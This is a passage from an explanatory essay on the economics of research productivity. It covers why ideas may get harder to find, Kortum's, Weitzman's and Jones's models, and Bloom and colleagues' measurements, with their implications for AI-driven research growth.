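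A machine that raised research effort only once would run into the same problem. If the economy with β at 3.1 increased its research tenfold and then held it at that level, growth would be back to 1.29% in less than 23 years and would keep falling. After about 90 years, an economy that had never had the machine but had increased its research effort by 4% a year would overtake this one.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how growth depends on β when research labour is fixed. Growth slows toward zero if β is above zero, stays constant if β is zero, and accelerates if β is below zero, because each discovery then makes the next proportional gain easier. A β below zero would lead directly to Good's explosion, but they report that β is well above zero in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

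### Population and the supply of researchers

A country can increase its research effort faster than its population for a long time by moving more people into research and educating them better. But the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%, so Jones concluded that in the long run the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, population growth of 1% a year supports productivity growth of only about 0.3% a year.

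Much of the growth in living standards since 1950 may therefore have come from sources that will run out. Jones's 2002 model attributes about 80% of American growth over that period to temporary factors, such as better education and the rising share of people in research. Ha and Howitt, who reject the theory behind the model, cite this as one of its striking implications. In Howitt's model, slower population growth would not by itself reduce productivity growth, so the size of the threat depends on which explanation is right.

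Hansen worried that slowing population growth would reduce investment and jobs. In Jones's model, the problem is a shortage of people to find ideas, which government spending on roads or defence would not solve.

Population growth is slowing in much of the world, and Japan's population has been falling since about 2010. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the combined population of high-income countries would shrink after 2050. If research effort shrinks too, the consequences are more serious than slow growth. If it fell by 1% a year in an economy with β at 3.1 and productivity growth of 1.29%, all future research would add up to only a hundred years' worth at the current level. Productivity would never rise above 1.7 times its starting point, because there would be too few people to find the useful ideas that remained.

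Machines could remove this limit because their number does not depend on how many children people have. But their number or ability would have to keep increasing, because a fixed stock of machines would lead to the same fading growth as a fixed number of scientists. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study the case in which the machines' discoveries and the income they generate support further research. They find that this can be enough to offset the rising difficulty of research.

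## Why later ideas may cost more than earlier ones

The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder, but it does not explain why. The reason matters because a machine could remove some causes and not others. For example, a tireless machine with wide knowledge would not need twenty years of schooling before it started work, but each new idea it tried might be no more likely to work than a person's.

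### Searching for a better idea

One possible cause is that a new idea is useful only if it is better than every earlier one, because nobody will pay for a worse method than the one they already have. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built this into a model in which researchers draw production methods of varying quality at random. He used the model to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

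If researchers have drawn n tickets and draw one more, each of the n + 1 tickets is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the newest one is a record is 1/(n + 1). That chance is one in ten after 9 draws and one in a thousand after 999. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) compares it to the chance that today is the hottest day on record in a town with a steady climate, which shrinks as more days are recorded. The rule holds whatever the numbers on the tickets. On average, the first hundred draws produce about five records and the first million only about fourteen.

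To keep setting records at a steady rate, researchers must therefore increase the total number of draws by a steady percentage, which means making more draws each year than the year before. That would explain why a growing number of scientists produced a constant number of patents.

How much each record improves on the last depends on how common very good ideas are. Kortum assumed that the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, as they are for wealth and city sizes. If the distribution's exponent is 3, doubling the quality you are looking for cuts the chance of finding it on any one draw to an eighth (1/2³), so doubling the quality of the best idea takes eight times as many draws in total. If the best of 1,000 draws has a quality of 10, it takes about 8,000 draws to reach 20 and 64,000 to reach 40. Total research then rises with the cube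 of productivity, so λ is 1 and β is 3 in the idea production function.

Kortum (1994) could not observe undiscovered ideas, so in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* he inferred their distribution from patenting and productivity growth. He reasoned that if the number of patents is constant and productivity grows at a constant rate, the average patent must improve productivity by a constant percentage. In his model, only Pareto distributions produce that result. The model therefore has to assume a Pareto distribution, but this is weak evidence that undiscovered ideas actually follow one. If their quality varied more as people's heights do, where nobody is twice as tall as the tallest person in a large town, productivity growth would fade away even if the number of researchers kept growing exponentially.

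The 1994 version also assumes that the pool of possible ideas researchers draw from never changes, so one discovery cannot make the next one easier. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* allows earlier discoveries to make later ones somewhat easier, but it limits the effect because patents per researcher would not have fallen if the effect were too strong.

A tireless machine could try ideas faster, but each try would have the same odds of success. If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, ten times as many tries make the best idea only about 2.2 times as good. Wide knowledge would improve the odds only if it helped the machine rule out bad ideas before trying them.

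The machine could also affect whether research is worth paying for. In Kortum's 1994 model, firms keep paying the rising cost of finding new inventions because population growth makes each patent more valuable. If the population stops growing, research eventually stops too. A machine that made each research attempt cheaper would delay that outcome, but would prevent it only if attempts kept getting cheaper.

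### The burden of knowledge

Researchers also have to learn what earlier researchers found. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, points out that an education, unlike a factory, can't be inherited. People learn at a limited speed, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation must either study longer or learn a smaller share of it. Studying longer leaves less time for inventing, and specialists need colleagues to supply what they don't know. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, possibly the only person in the world who did.

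Benjamin Jones looked for these effects in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 technological fields he examined. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which he interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. The average age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.

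The finding about age is the least secure. Patents do not give inventors' ages, so Jones looked up names and postcodes on a website of birth dates and found a match for only about 7.5% of American inventors. Inventors gave a postcode only if they had not yet assigned the patent to an employer, so his sample over-represents independent inventors. He also had to limit the sample to people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, because he could not see patents from before 1975.

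Longer education and narrower expertise are hard to explain together unless there is more to learn. If the amount of knowledge in a field had stayed the same, people who studied for longer should have ended up knowing more of it. Taken separately, each trend could have other explanations. For instance, cheaper communication might have made teams larger.

In a comparison of fields at a single time, teams were larger and inventors more specialised where patents drew on more earlier patents. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Yet inventors in almost every field received their first patent at about age 29. Jones's explanation is that people avoid a field that takes longer to learn unless it pays better, so the extra knowledge leads to narrower specialists instead of longer training.

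The lost years are probably the smaller part of the problem. If the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade for a century, a 35-year career would shrink by less than a fifth, which is little compared with a sixfold rise in research employment over four decades. Great inventors may lose more. *Age and Great Invention* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) found that they had become especially unproductive when young and did not make up for it after middle age. But if the burden of knowledge explains much of the rise in research effort, narrower expertise probably matters more than lost years, perhaps because specialists miss connections between fields.

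The growing amount that inventors must learn is the cause that a machine could come closest to removing. Once one copy of a program has learned a field, its owner can copy what it knows, and a short life does not force any copy to specialise. A machine would not depend on either of the remedies that Benjamin Jones considered. He thought that faster teaching might one day offset the growth of knowledge, though human physiology probably limits how fast people can learn. He also hoped that a scientific revolution might simplify a field and leave less to learn.

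This makes it harder to predict how quickly research would become more difficult for a machine. In Benjamin Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as a shortage of easy ideas does, so economists cannot tell from growth data how much each contributes. Suppose β is 3 for human researchers. It might be well below 3 for machines if most of that comes from the burden of knowledge, but it would still be close to 3 if nearly all of it comes from Kortum's odds. Estimates of β based on human researchers could therefore be too high for machines.

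### Duplicated work

Duplication makes research less productive even when ideas are no harder to find. Suppose a field has 100 promising projects, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers will cover 9.6 different projects on average and twenty will cover 18.2, so doubling the researchers nearly doubles the results. But 100 researchers cover only about 63 projects and 200 cover about 87, an increase of 37%. In the equation, λ has fallen from about 0.93 to about 0.45, although the researchers are just as able and the projects just as easy. So λ may not be fixed, since it depends on the number of researchers per promising project.

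Secrecy and patents make this worse. Firms hide their plans from competitors, and several may knowingly race for the same valuable invention because only one can patent it. Inventors in a crowded field can expect to earn less, so some will go elsewhere, which partly offsets the problem. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) allows for crowding in its main example by assuming the equivalent of a λ of 0.5, a value it does not measure.

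An organisation that ran all the machines could remove much of this waste by giving each a different project. In the example, 100 machines would then cover all 100 projects instead of 63. Without coordination, however, copies of one program might do worse than people, because their shared training may well lead them to the same choice. In the extreme case, all 100 would work on a single project. Competing companies would still have the same reasons to keep secrets. Even with perfect coordination, a machine could not start work that depends on the result of an unfinished experiment.

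Some evidence suggests that scientists who use AI have become more alike in the topics they choose. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao and colleagues studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The narrowing is small, and productive scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt AI. By contrast, Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shifted basic research towards proteins whose structures had previously been unknown. Whether AI concentrates research or spreads it out probably depends on whether it makes neglected subjects easier to study.

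### Combining old ideas

In Kortum's drum, drawing one ticket adds no others. But many inventions combine existing ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper and ink with a wine press. Charles Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents that combine existing technologies in a new way rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades.

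Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to make new ones. As Machlup had also noticed, the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. For example, 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by a shortage of new ideas than by people's ability to process them into something usable.

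Suppose that one in every 100 pairs of ideas produces a useful new idea. Researchers who start with 100 ideas test all 4,950 pairs and gain about 50 new ideas. These create 6,225 further pairs, which yield about 62 more ideas. The next three rounds yield about 112, 300 and 1,420, but the fifth round requires about 142,000 tests. If researchers can do only 5,000 tests per round, they gain about 50 ideas each time, however many pairs remain untested, so percentage growth falls as the stock of ideas rises.

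Weitzman's account is the most favourable one for a machine that does research. If too few people are available to examine combinations of ideas, a machine that can work without rest and has read the literature in every field would come close to filling the shortage. But examining a combination often takes physical work, such as growing a plant, and the machine's reading can speed this up only if it helps predict the outcome.

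Another problem with relying on the number of combinations is that most of them may be useless. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* addresses this objection by treating each combination as one of Kortum's tickets. Most are bad, a few are good, and people use only the best.

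In his model, each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make about a million. If very good recipes are rare enough, the quality of the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so squaring that number doubles the quality of the best recipe. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes, and therefore also doubles the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients that researchers have examined grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. Steady growth in this model doesn't require Kortum's Pareto distribution.

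The table applies Jones's approximate formulas to three possible patterns in the quality of ideas. The last column assumes that each researcher examines a fixed number of new ingredients a year.

| How the quality of ideas varies | Draws needed to double the best of 1,000 | Ingredients needed to double the best, starting from 10 | β when researchers combine ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto with exponent 3 (excellent ideas fairly common) | 8,000 | 13 | 0 |
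| Exponential (excellent ideas rare) | 1 million | 20 | 1 |
| Normal (excellent ideas very rare) | 1 trillion | 40 | 2 |

In the exponential and normal cases, β is above zero, so steady growth still depends on a growing number of researchers, as in Jones's earlier models. In the Pareto case, three more ingredients are always enough to make the best recipe twice as good, so β is zero, as in Romer's model. A growing number of researchers or machines would then make growth accelerate without limit. So whether a machine that combined ideas would cause explosive growth depends largely on how common excellent ideas are among the untried ones.

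Patents provide some evidence. In Kortum's model each improvement is large and the number of patents should stay constant, whereas in the exponential and normal cases improvements are small and the number should rise. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. In 2019 they received 186,000, and foreigners received slightly more. Jones calculates that if each of these patents were as large an improvement as Kortum assumed, economic growth would be about eight times as fast, which it isn't.

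Changes in patent law might account for the difference, so Jones also looked at a count of breakthrough patents, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the century, but was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then jumped. The evidence favours combination over Kortum's version, but not by enough to tell which row of the table is right.

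The model also assumes that researchers can search through a number of recipes that doubles with every new ingredient. Jones replies that good researchers discard most bad combinations at once, as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. That is plausible for an obviously bad combination like chicken ice cream, but less so for a drug that looks promising and fails after years of trials. If researchers have to test even a small fixed fraction of the recipes, the number to test soon exceeds their capacity, and Weitzman's limit applies again.

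Jones also simplifies by treating every recipe as an independent draw, which may make growth look easier than it is. Two recipes that share 19 of their 20 ingredients will often be about equally good, so a million similar recipes may amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. Jones thinks his result probably holds if the similarity in quality fades quickly as recipes diverge, but he does not examine the case in detail.

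### Choosing which combinations to try

The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have studied how AI could help when there are too many combinations to test. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the three economists' models treat research as a search in which AI predicts which combinations are most likely to work, so that scientists can test those first. Even unreliable predictions can save a lot of work. Suppose that ten of 1,000 molecules would make a useful drug. A laboratory that tests them in random order needs about 91 tests on average to find the first. If a program can produce a shortlist of 50 that contains five of the ten, the laboratory needs between eight and nine tests on average.

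A machine could use predictions to avoid tests that are likely to fail, but research may still get harder. A program that makes each test worth ten has the same effect as a tenfold increase in research effort. If β is above zero, that increase raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The predictions would have to keep improving to keep offsetting the rising difficulty.

Charles Jones notes that in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's growth model, extra combinations eventually stop adding to the number of new ideas, and that they assumed this to prevent explosive growth. The assumption makes the model easier to work with, but it also means that the absence of explosive growth in the model is not evidence that it could not happen.

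Prediction is also likely to work best close to what people already know, because a program learns from past results. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Lou and Wu (2021) and Tranchero (2024), who found that AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty and in firms with enough expertise to recognise false positives. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so these results may understate what current ones can do. But any machine would still have difficulty making predictions in a new field with few results to learn from, and some of the most valuable combinations may be in such fields.

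*Bridging Distant Ideas* examines whether firms combine similar ideas or distant ones. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger gains. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, so firms at first become more ambitious as they automate more of their research. But a firm profits from an invention only until a competitor replaces it, and its competitors have AI too. A distant combination also gives competitors more new opportunities, which shortens the time the firm has to recover its costs. Beyond a certain level of automation, this faster replacement can outweigh the help from AI, and firms return to safer combinations.

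In the main example, firms are most ambitious when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Beyond that point they aim for smaller discoveries, but these come often enough that knowledge keeps growing faster as automation increases. In another example, distant discoveries bring larger gains but also open up more opportunities for competitors. Ambition then peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks. Growth peaks at about 70%, and further automation slows it.

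This possibility is interesting, but it is weak evidence of a limit on what machines could discover. The model uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates, and the slowdown appears with only some of them. If distant discoveries gave competitors no more openings than nearby ones did, more automation would never make firms less ambitious. The slowdown also comes from how firms make money, not from the ideas or the machines. A government laboratory or a company with no competitors would have no reason to fear that someone would replace its invention.

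The economist Joshua Gans, whose models Bazzichi and colleagues also describe, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about ambition. In his account, weak AI encourages scientists to fill in details of well-understood subjects, and only highly capable AI leads them to explore new ones. Growth can still slow, because exploration spreads knowledge more thinly. The two accounts make such different assumptions that it would be premature to use either to estimate the level of automation at which growth would slow.

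### Whether useful ideas could run out

Individual technologies have limits. A lamp cannot turn more than 100% of its electricity into light, so once lamps are 50% efficient, no inventor, however intelligent, can more than double their efficiency.

The number of things to try is finite, but too large for any machine to try them all. Twenty steps in making a computer chip have more than two billion billion possible orders. Someone who had tried one order every second since the beginning of the universe would have tried less than a fifth of them. Romer calculated that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set make more combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

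An almost endless supply of ideas does not guarantee unlimited improvement, however. Suppose the tickets in Kortum's drum carry numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100. On average, the best of 9 draws is 90, the best of 99 is 99, and the best of 999 is 99.9. The chance of a record falls just as it did before, and records never stop. But after 999 draws, all the remaining records together can add only about 0.1. Researchers could keep making real improvements forever and hardly raise anyone's standard of living.

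Technology as a whole may have no ceiling even if each individual technology does. When lamps can no longer improve, inventors can work on something else, just as new industries replaced Kuznets's aging ones. The huge number of possible combinations makes it likely that many new technologies remain to be found, but it doesn't show how valuable they are. Past growth doesn't show whether there is an overall ceiling either, because a long run of successful inventions would be expected whether there is no ceiling or one that is still far away.

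If there is a ceiling, a machine could not raise it and would only bring people to it sooner.

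## What the measurements of research productivity show

Theories of duplication, record-setting and combination explain why research might get harder, but not how much harder it has become. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known attempt to measure this. It compares research effort with progress in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy as a whole. In nearly every case, effort rose steeply while progress, in percentage terms, rose much less or slowed. The studies of single products also test Young's claim that improving any one product gets no harder.

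### How to count researchers

An earlier working paper by the same team, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the method. Companies usually publish how much they spend on research, but not how many researchers that money pays for. The team therefore divided spending by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. If a company's research spending rises from $10 million to $40 million while those average earnings rise from $50,000 to $100,000, its spending quadruples but its research effort only doubles, from 200 researchers to 400.

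Dividing research spending by consumer prices would exaggerate the increase in research. Pay rises faster than prices in a growing economy, so a company that employed the same 200 people for decades would appear to do more research every year. Research budgets also cover equipment and materials, and the method converts that spending into the number of researchers the same money could have hired.

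The method also partly accounts for differences in ability. If a company expands by hiring less able researchers and pays them less, its measured effort rises by less than its headcount. This works only to the extent that pay reflects research ability.

The team set λ, the exponent for duplicated work, at 1. They thought duplication would matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles overnight, and they noted that economists don't agree on a value. They also pointed out that halving the growth of research effort, which they considered an extreme adjustment, would not change their main conclusion.

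### Computer chips

Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, growing roughly 35% a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats this growth rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Research effort rose more than 18-fold over the period. Since the growth rate was unchanged, research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its starting level, halving every ten years.

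The measured fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were, so a lot of its later research may have had little to do with packing transistors more tightly. When the team counted each company's research in proportion to its semiconductor patents, the fall was eightfold. A broader count gave a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel was a very young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research, so that number mostly reflects Intel's growth.

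*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bui 2025), a set of slides on the published article, reports that the team replaced transistor counts with total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry as a further check, and found that research productivity fell between 5- and 13-fold. The blog Nintil used consumer prices instead of wages and also found that the result held.

Chip companies also benefit from discoveries that others fund, such as those in materials science. This outside help makes the companies' own researchers look more productive, so it could explain a decline only if it had grown more slowly than the companies' own research.

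Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried to show how easily the chip result could change. They first halved the eightfold figure by assuming that much semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells. They then supposed that the typical researcher had fallen from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75% and had a quarter as many ideas, which removed the rest of the increase. Finally, they supposed that older, more bureaucratic companies get half as much from each researcher. On these assumptions, ideas for denser chips have become twice as easy to find.

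Guzey and his co-authors themselves consider it very unlikely that the effort behind each doubling stayed constant. Their adjustment for solar cells is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, although the halving is a guess. The adjustments for talent and bureaucracy instead offer reasons why a given amount of research now achieves less. If they are right, the decline does not come from the transistors themselves, but a company still has to pay far more for the next doubling.

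### Crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and his co-authors compared growth in American crop yields per acre with research on each crop between 1969 and 2009. They chose yield per acre because seed research affects it directly, whereas output per farmer also depends on tractors. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold while yield growth fell by more than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. If research on protecting corn from pests and weeds is included, productivity fell by a factor of 12.

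Cotton is an exception. Its yields grew faster at the end of the period than at the beginning, and on the broader count its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. The published abstract's claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is therefore slightly too strong. The title of Clancy's review of this and related evidence, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, is more accurate.

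It seems unlikely that the results are due to farmers planting on worse land, which would hide improvements in the seeds. The area planted with some of the crops shrank, and according to Bui, the team calculated that land would have had to deteriorate implausibly fast to explain the results.

The medical evidence is weaker. Few countries publish research spending by disease, so the team counted scientific papers and clinical trials instead, and compared them with the years of life that people gained as death rates fell. Research productivity for heart disease fell fivefold when measured with papers and 25-fold when measured with trials. For all cancers, it fell 1.2-fold and 4.8-fold respectively. The gap between the two measures is a reason for doubt, since doctors may run more trials because they have become more careful about evidence. Deaths from heart disease also depend on how many people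 smoke.

Cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining in productivity. New fields might often follow this pattern, with a few early discoveries giving researchers the tools to make others. If so, studies that begin when a technology is mature will miss the years when research was getting easier.

Guzey and his co-authors object that Bloom and his co-authors measure medicine differently from the other cases. Progress in chips and crops is measured as a percentage gain, but progress in medicine is measured in years. Guzey and his co-authors calculate that research productivity would fall 1.9-fold if life expectancy were measured in percentages, and rise 1.2-fold under another plausible formula. The criticism is fair. Bloom and his co-authors chose years because life expectancy tends to rise by steady amounts, but crop yields do too, and they measured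 those in percentages.

Drug approvals provide a simpler measure. The number of drugs with new active ingredients that American regulators approved per unit of research effort fell by 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015, halving about every 20 years. Stricter approval requirements might explain part of this decline, because longer trials raise the cost of each drug even when promising molecules are as common as ever.

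To see whether these cases were typical, the team examined publicly traded American companies, using sales growth as a rough sign of successful research. Among the 469 companies they could follow across three decades, sales growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of nine, and about 88% of the companies saw a decline. Hardly any had roughly constant research productivity.

This is useful evidence against the idea that case studies pick out technologies whose progress is already slowing, but sales growth is a poor measure of ideas. A company can lose sales because a competitor has a better idea, and companies often go public while young and grow more slowly as they age, as Kuznets found for industries. The team also left out decades in which a company's sales shrank, although counting them as 1% growth still gave an eightfold fall in research productivity. Census data on American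 manufacturers, which include companies outside the stock market, showed a decline of 7.8% a year, or 6% when the researchers counted scientists directly instead of dividing spending by pay.

Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the same approach to firms in Germany and China and found declines in both countries. China's decline may be different in kind, because its firms expanded research very quickly while still catching up with foreign technology.

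### The whole economy

Case studies cannot show whether invention in general gets harder. Bloom has said that progress in individual areas obviously slows, and that the important question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in total factor productivity in the United States with national investment in research and other intellectual products. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity, which is growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, or by about 5% a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

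The rate of decline varied a good deal. Research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, partly because the computer boom of the 1990s slowed the decline. The investment figures also include books, music and films, which few people would expect to raise productivity elsewhere. But these details are small compared with the overall 41-fold fall.

Research productivity could still be constant for new kinds of product, but only if nearly all the extra researchers went into improving existing products while the number inventing new kinds stayed the same. Bloom and his co-authors concede that this is possible but think it unlikely, since a growing economy has no obvious reason to keep its most productive kind of research at a constant size.

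The table shows the values of β, the exponent for rising difficulty, from their results. They calculated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of whatever the research improves.

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −5.1% | about 13 | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
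| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 |
| Listed companies, by sales | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

The working paper gave a β of 3.4 for the whole economy, and the published article gave 3.1. The difference is small, since a 5.1% annual decline in research productivity gives 3.4 if the economy's productivity grows by 1.5% a year and 3.1 if it grows by 1.65%.

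A larger uncertainty comes from assuming that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's work, duplication explains part of the fall in research productivity, and rising difficulty explains less of it. The same American figures give a β of about 2.4 when λ is 0.75 and about 1.8 when λ is 0.5.

Yet this hardly changes the estimate of what a machine could achieve. A tenfold increase in research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 10^(λ/β), which is 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 for these three pairs of values. The historical record gives a much more reliable estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either value alone. Combining a λ of 0.5 with a β of 3.1 gives a multiple of only 1.45, which understates the gain because those two values do not fit the same history.

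### Why chips have the smallest β

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is only a fifteenth of β for the economy. This is because β measures how much harder research gets with each gain, not with each year, and chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If each doubling makes the next one 14% harder, then after 21 or 22 doublings the next is 18 times harder than the first.

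American productivity, by contrast, takes about 42 years to double at 1.65% a year. With β at 3.1, one doubling means that sustaining the same growth rate takes 8.6 times as much research. Each doubling in chip research adds much less difficulty, but the industry has gone through many more of them in quick succession.

The chip industry could progress so fast because it kept hiring researchers. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that chips attracted so much research because they are useful in almost every industry, so each improvement found a large market. Research productivity fell partly because all this research used up the easier ideas.

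The β of 0.2 for chip design depends on the choice of what to measure, so it does not show that chip designers have unusually easy problems. If the benefit to users grows only with the square root of the number of transistors, then usefulness has grown by about 17.5% a year instead of 35%, and β is 0.4. A doubling of transistors is not worth as much as a doubling of everything the economy produces. Comparing β across fields therefore shows how difficulty relates to a particular measure of progress, not how difficult the fields are in themselves.

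### Whether to expect percentage growth

Brad DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the standard that all these calculations use. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he agreed that ideas are getting harder to find if the test is whether a fixed number of researchers can produce constant percentage growth, but he asked why that should be the test. Nobody expects a fixed team of builders to increase the number of houses in a town by the same percentage every year.

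The measurements by Bloom and his co-authors are useful for testing economic theory. Romer's model and many later ones predict that a constant number of researchers will produce constant percentage growth, and the measurements show that this prediction is wrong. Bloom and his co-authors concede that their title, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They did not count ideas, so the paper doesn't show that researchers find fewer than before, though readers who know only the title could easily suppose it does.

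For chips, the choice of standard reverses the result. Guzey and his co-authors calculate that if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. Both descriptions are correct, because a modern chip designer adds far more transistors than a designer in 1971 did, but far fewer in proportion to the number already on the chip.

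The standard matters much less for most of the other cases. American productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 1% gain was about three times as large in absolute terms by the end. Measured in amounts instead of percentages, research productivity still fell about 12-fold. The next table shows the same conversion for crops, using the yield growth that the published estimates imply.

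| Case | Fall measured in percentages | Fall measured in amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 41-fold | about 12-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 52-fold | about 30-fold |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 19-fold | about 12-fold |
| Wheat, seed research only | 12-fold | about 8-fold |
| Cotton, seed research only | 4-fold | about 2-fold |
| Computer chips | 18-fold | none (a rise of about 64,000-fold) |

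When β is above 1, researchers achieve less by either standard. DeLong's question is therefore a serious objection to the chip study, the example most people remember, but not to the result for the economy.

In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon of New York University studied productivity in many countries over long periods and found that it tends to rise by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If he is right, a falling percentage growth rate is to be expected and needs no special explanation. Guzey and his co-authors likewise point out that American productivity rose in a nearly straight line from 1950 to 2014.

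But linear growth in productivity does not mean that research productivity is constant. If productivity rises by the same amount each year while research effort grows 23-fold, each researcher adds a twenty-third as much as before. Philippon's finding is more troubling for people who think research drives productivity. If a country multiplies its research and its yearly gains stay the same size, that could mean the extra research offset rising difficulty, or that productivity depends mainly on something else.

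### What the productivity figures leave out

Guzey and his co-authors also object that total factor productivity is a bad measure of invention. American productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, yields of the four crops rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled, and nobody attributes the fall to lost technology.

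Some inventions reduce measured output. Encyclopaedia Britannica stopped printing in 2012 after people turned to Wikipedia. Encyclopaedia sales had counted towards national income, but Wikipedia is free and adds almost nothing to it.

These examples show that productivity over a decade, or in a badly run economy, is a poor measure of invention, but they may not overturn the American result over seventy years. According to Bui, the published article argues that research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so a better measure of progress would overturn that result only if it showed growth rates doubling just as often. Since effort rose 23-fold, an economy with true growth of 2% in the 1930s would have needed 46% in the 2000s. Free encyclopaedias and maps are valuable, but not plausibly enough to account for growth that high.

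If the statistics had understated growth by a constant amount, research productivity would still have fallen, but β would be lower. If they had missed one percentage point of growth in every year since 1930, productivity would have risen much further than recorded, the same increase in research effort would have produced larger gains, and β would be nearer to 2 than to 3. The evidence that research productivity has fallen is therefore much firmer than the estimate of 3.1 for β.

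### Whether researchers have become less able

Machlup feared that a growing research workforce would draw in less able people, which would lower research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this explains a substantial part of the measured decline. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also disputes that the cause is inherent in ideas.

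Bloom and his co-authors thought that dividing research spending by pay would account for differences in researchers' ability, because less able researchers earn less. But they used the average graduate's earnings, and far more people now go to university. If the average graduate has become less able, graduate pay has risen more slowly than pay for a given level of ability, and dividing by it makes research effort appear to grow faster than it did. They found similar results when they divided by national income per person instead, which is reassuring, though that doesn't measure ability directly.

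The differences between researchers are large. Guzey and his co-authors cite a long-running American study of mathematically gifted young people. Those in the top 0.25% were later about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those between the top 0.75% and the top 1%. If research depends heavily on a few exceptional people, expanding the workforce may increase output much less than it increases the payroll.

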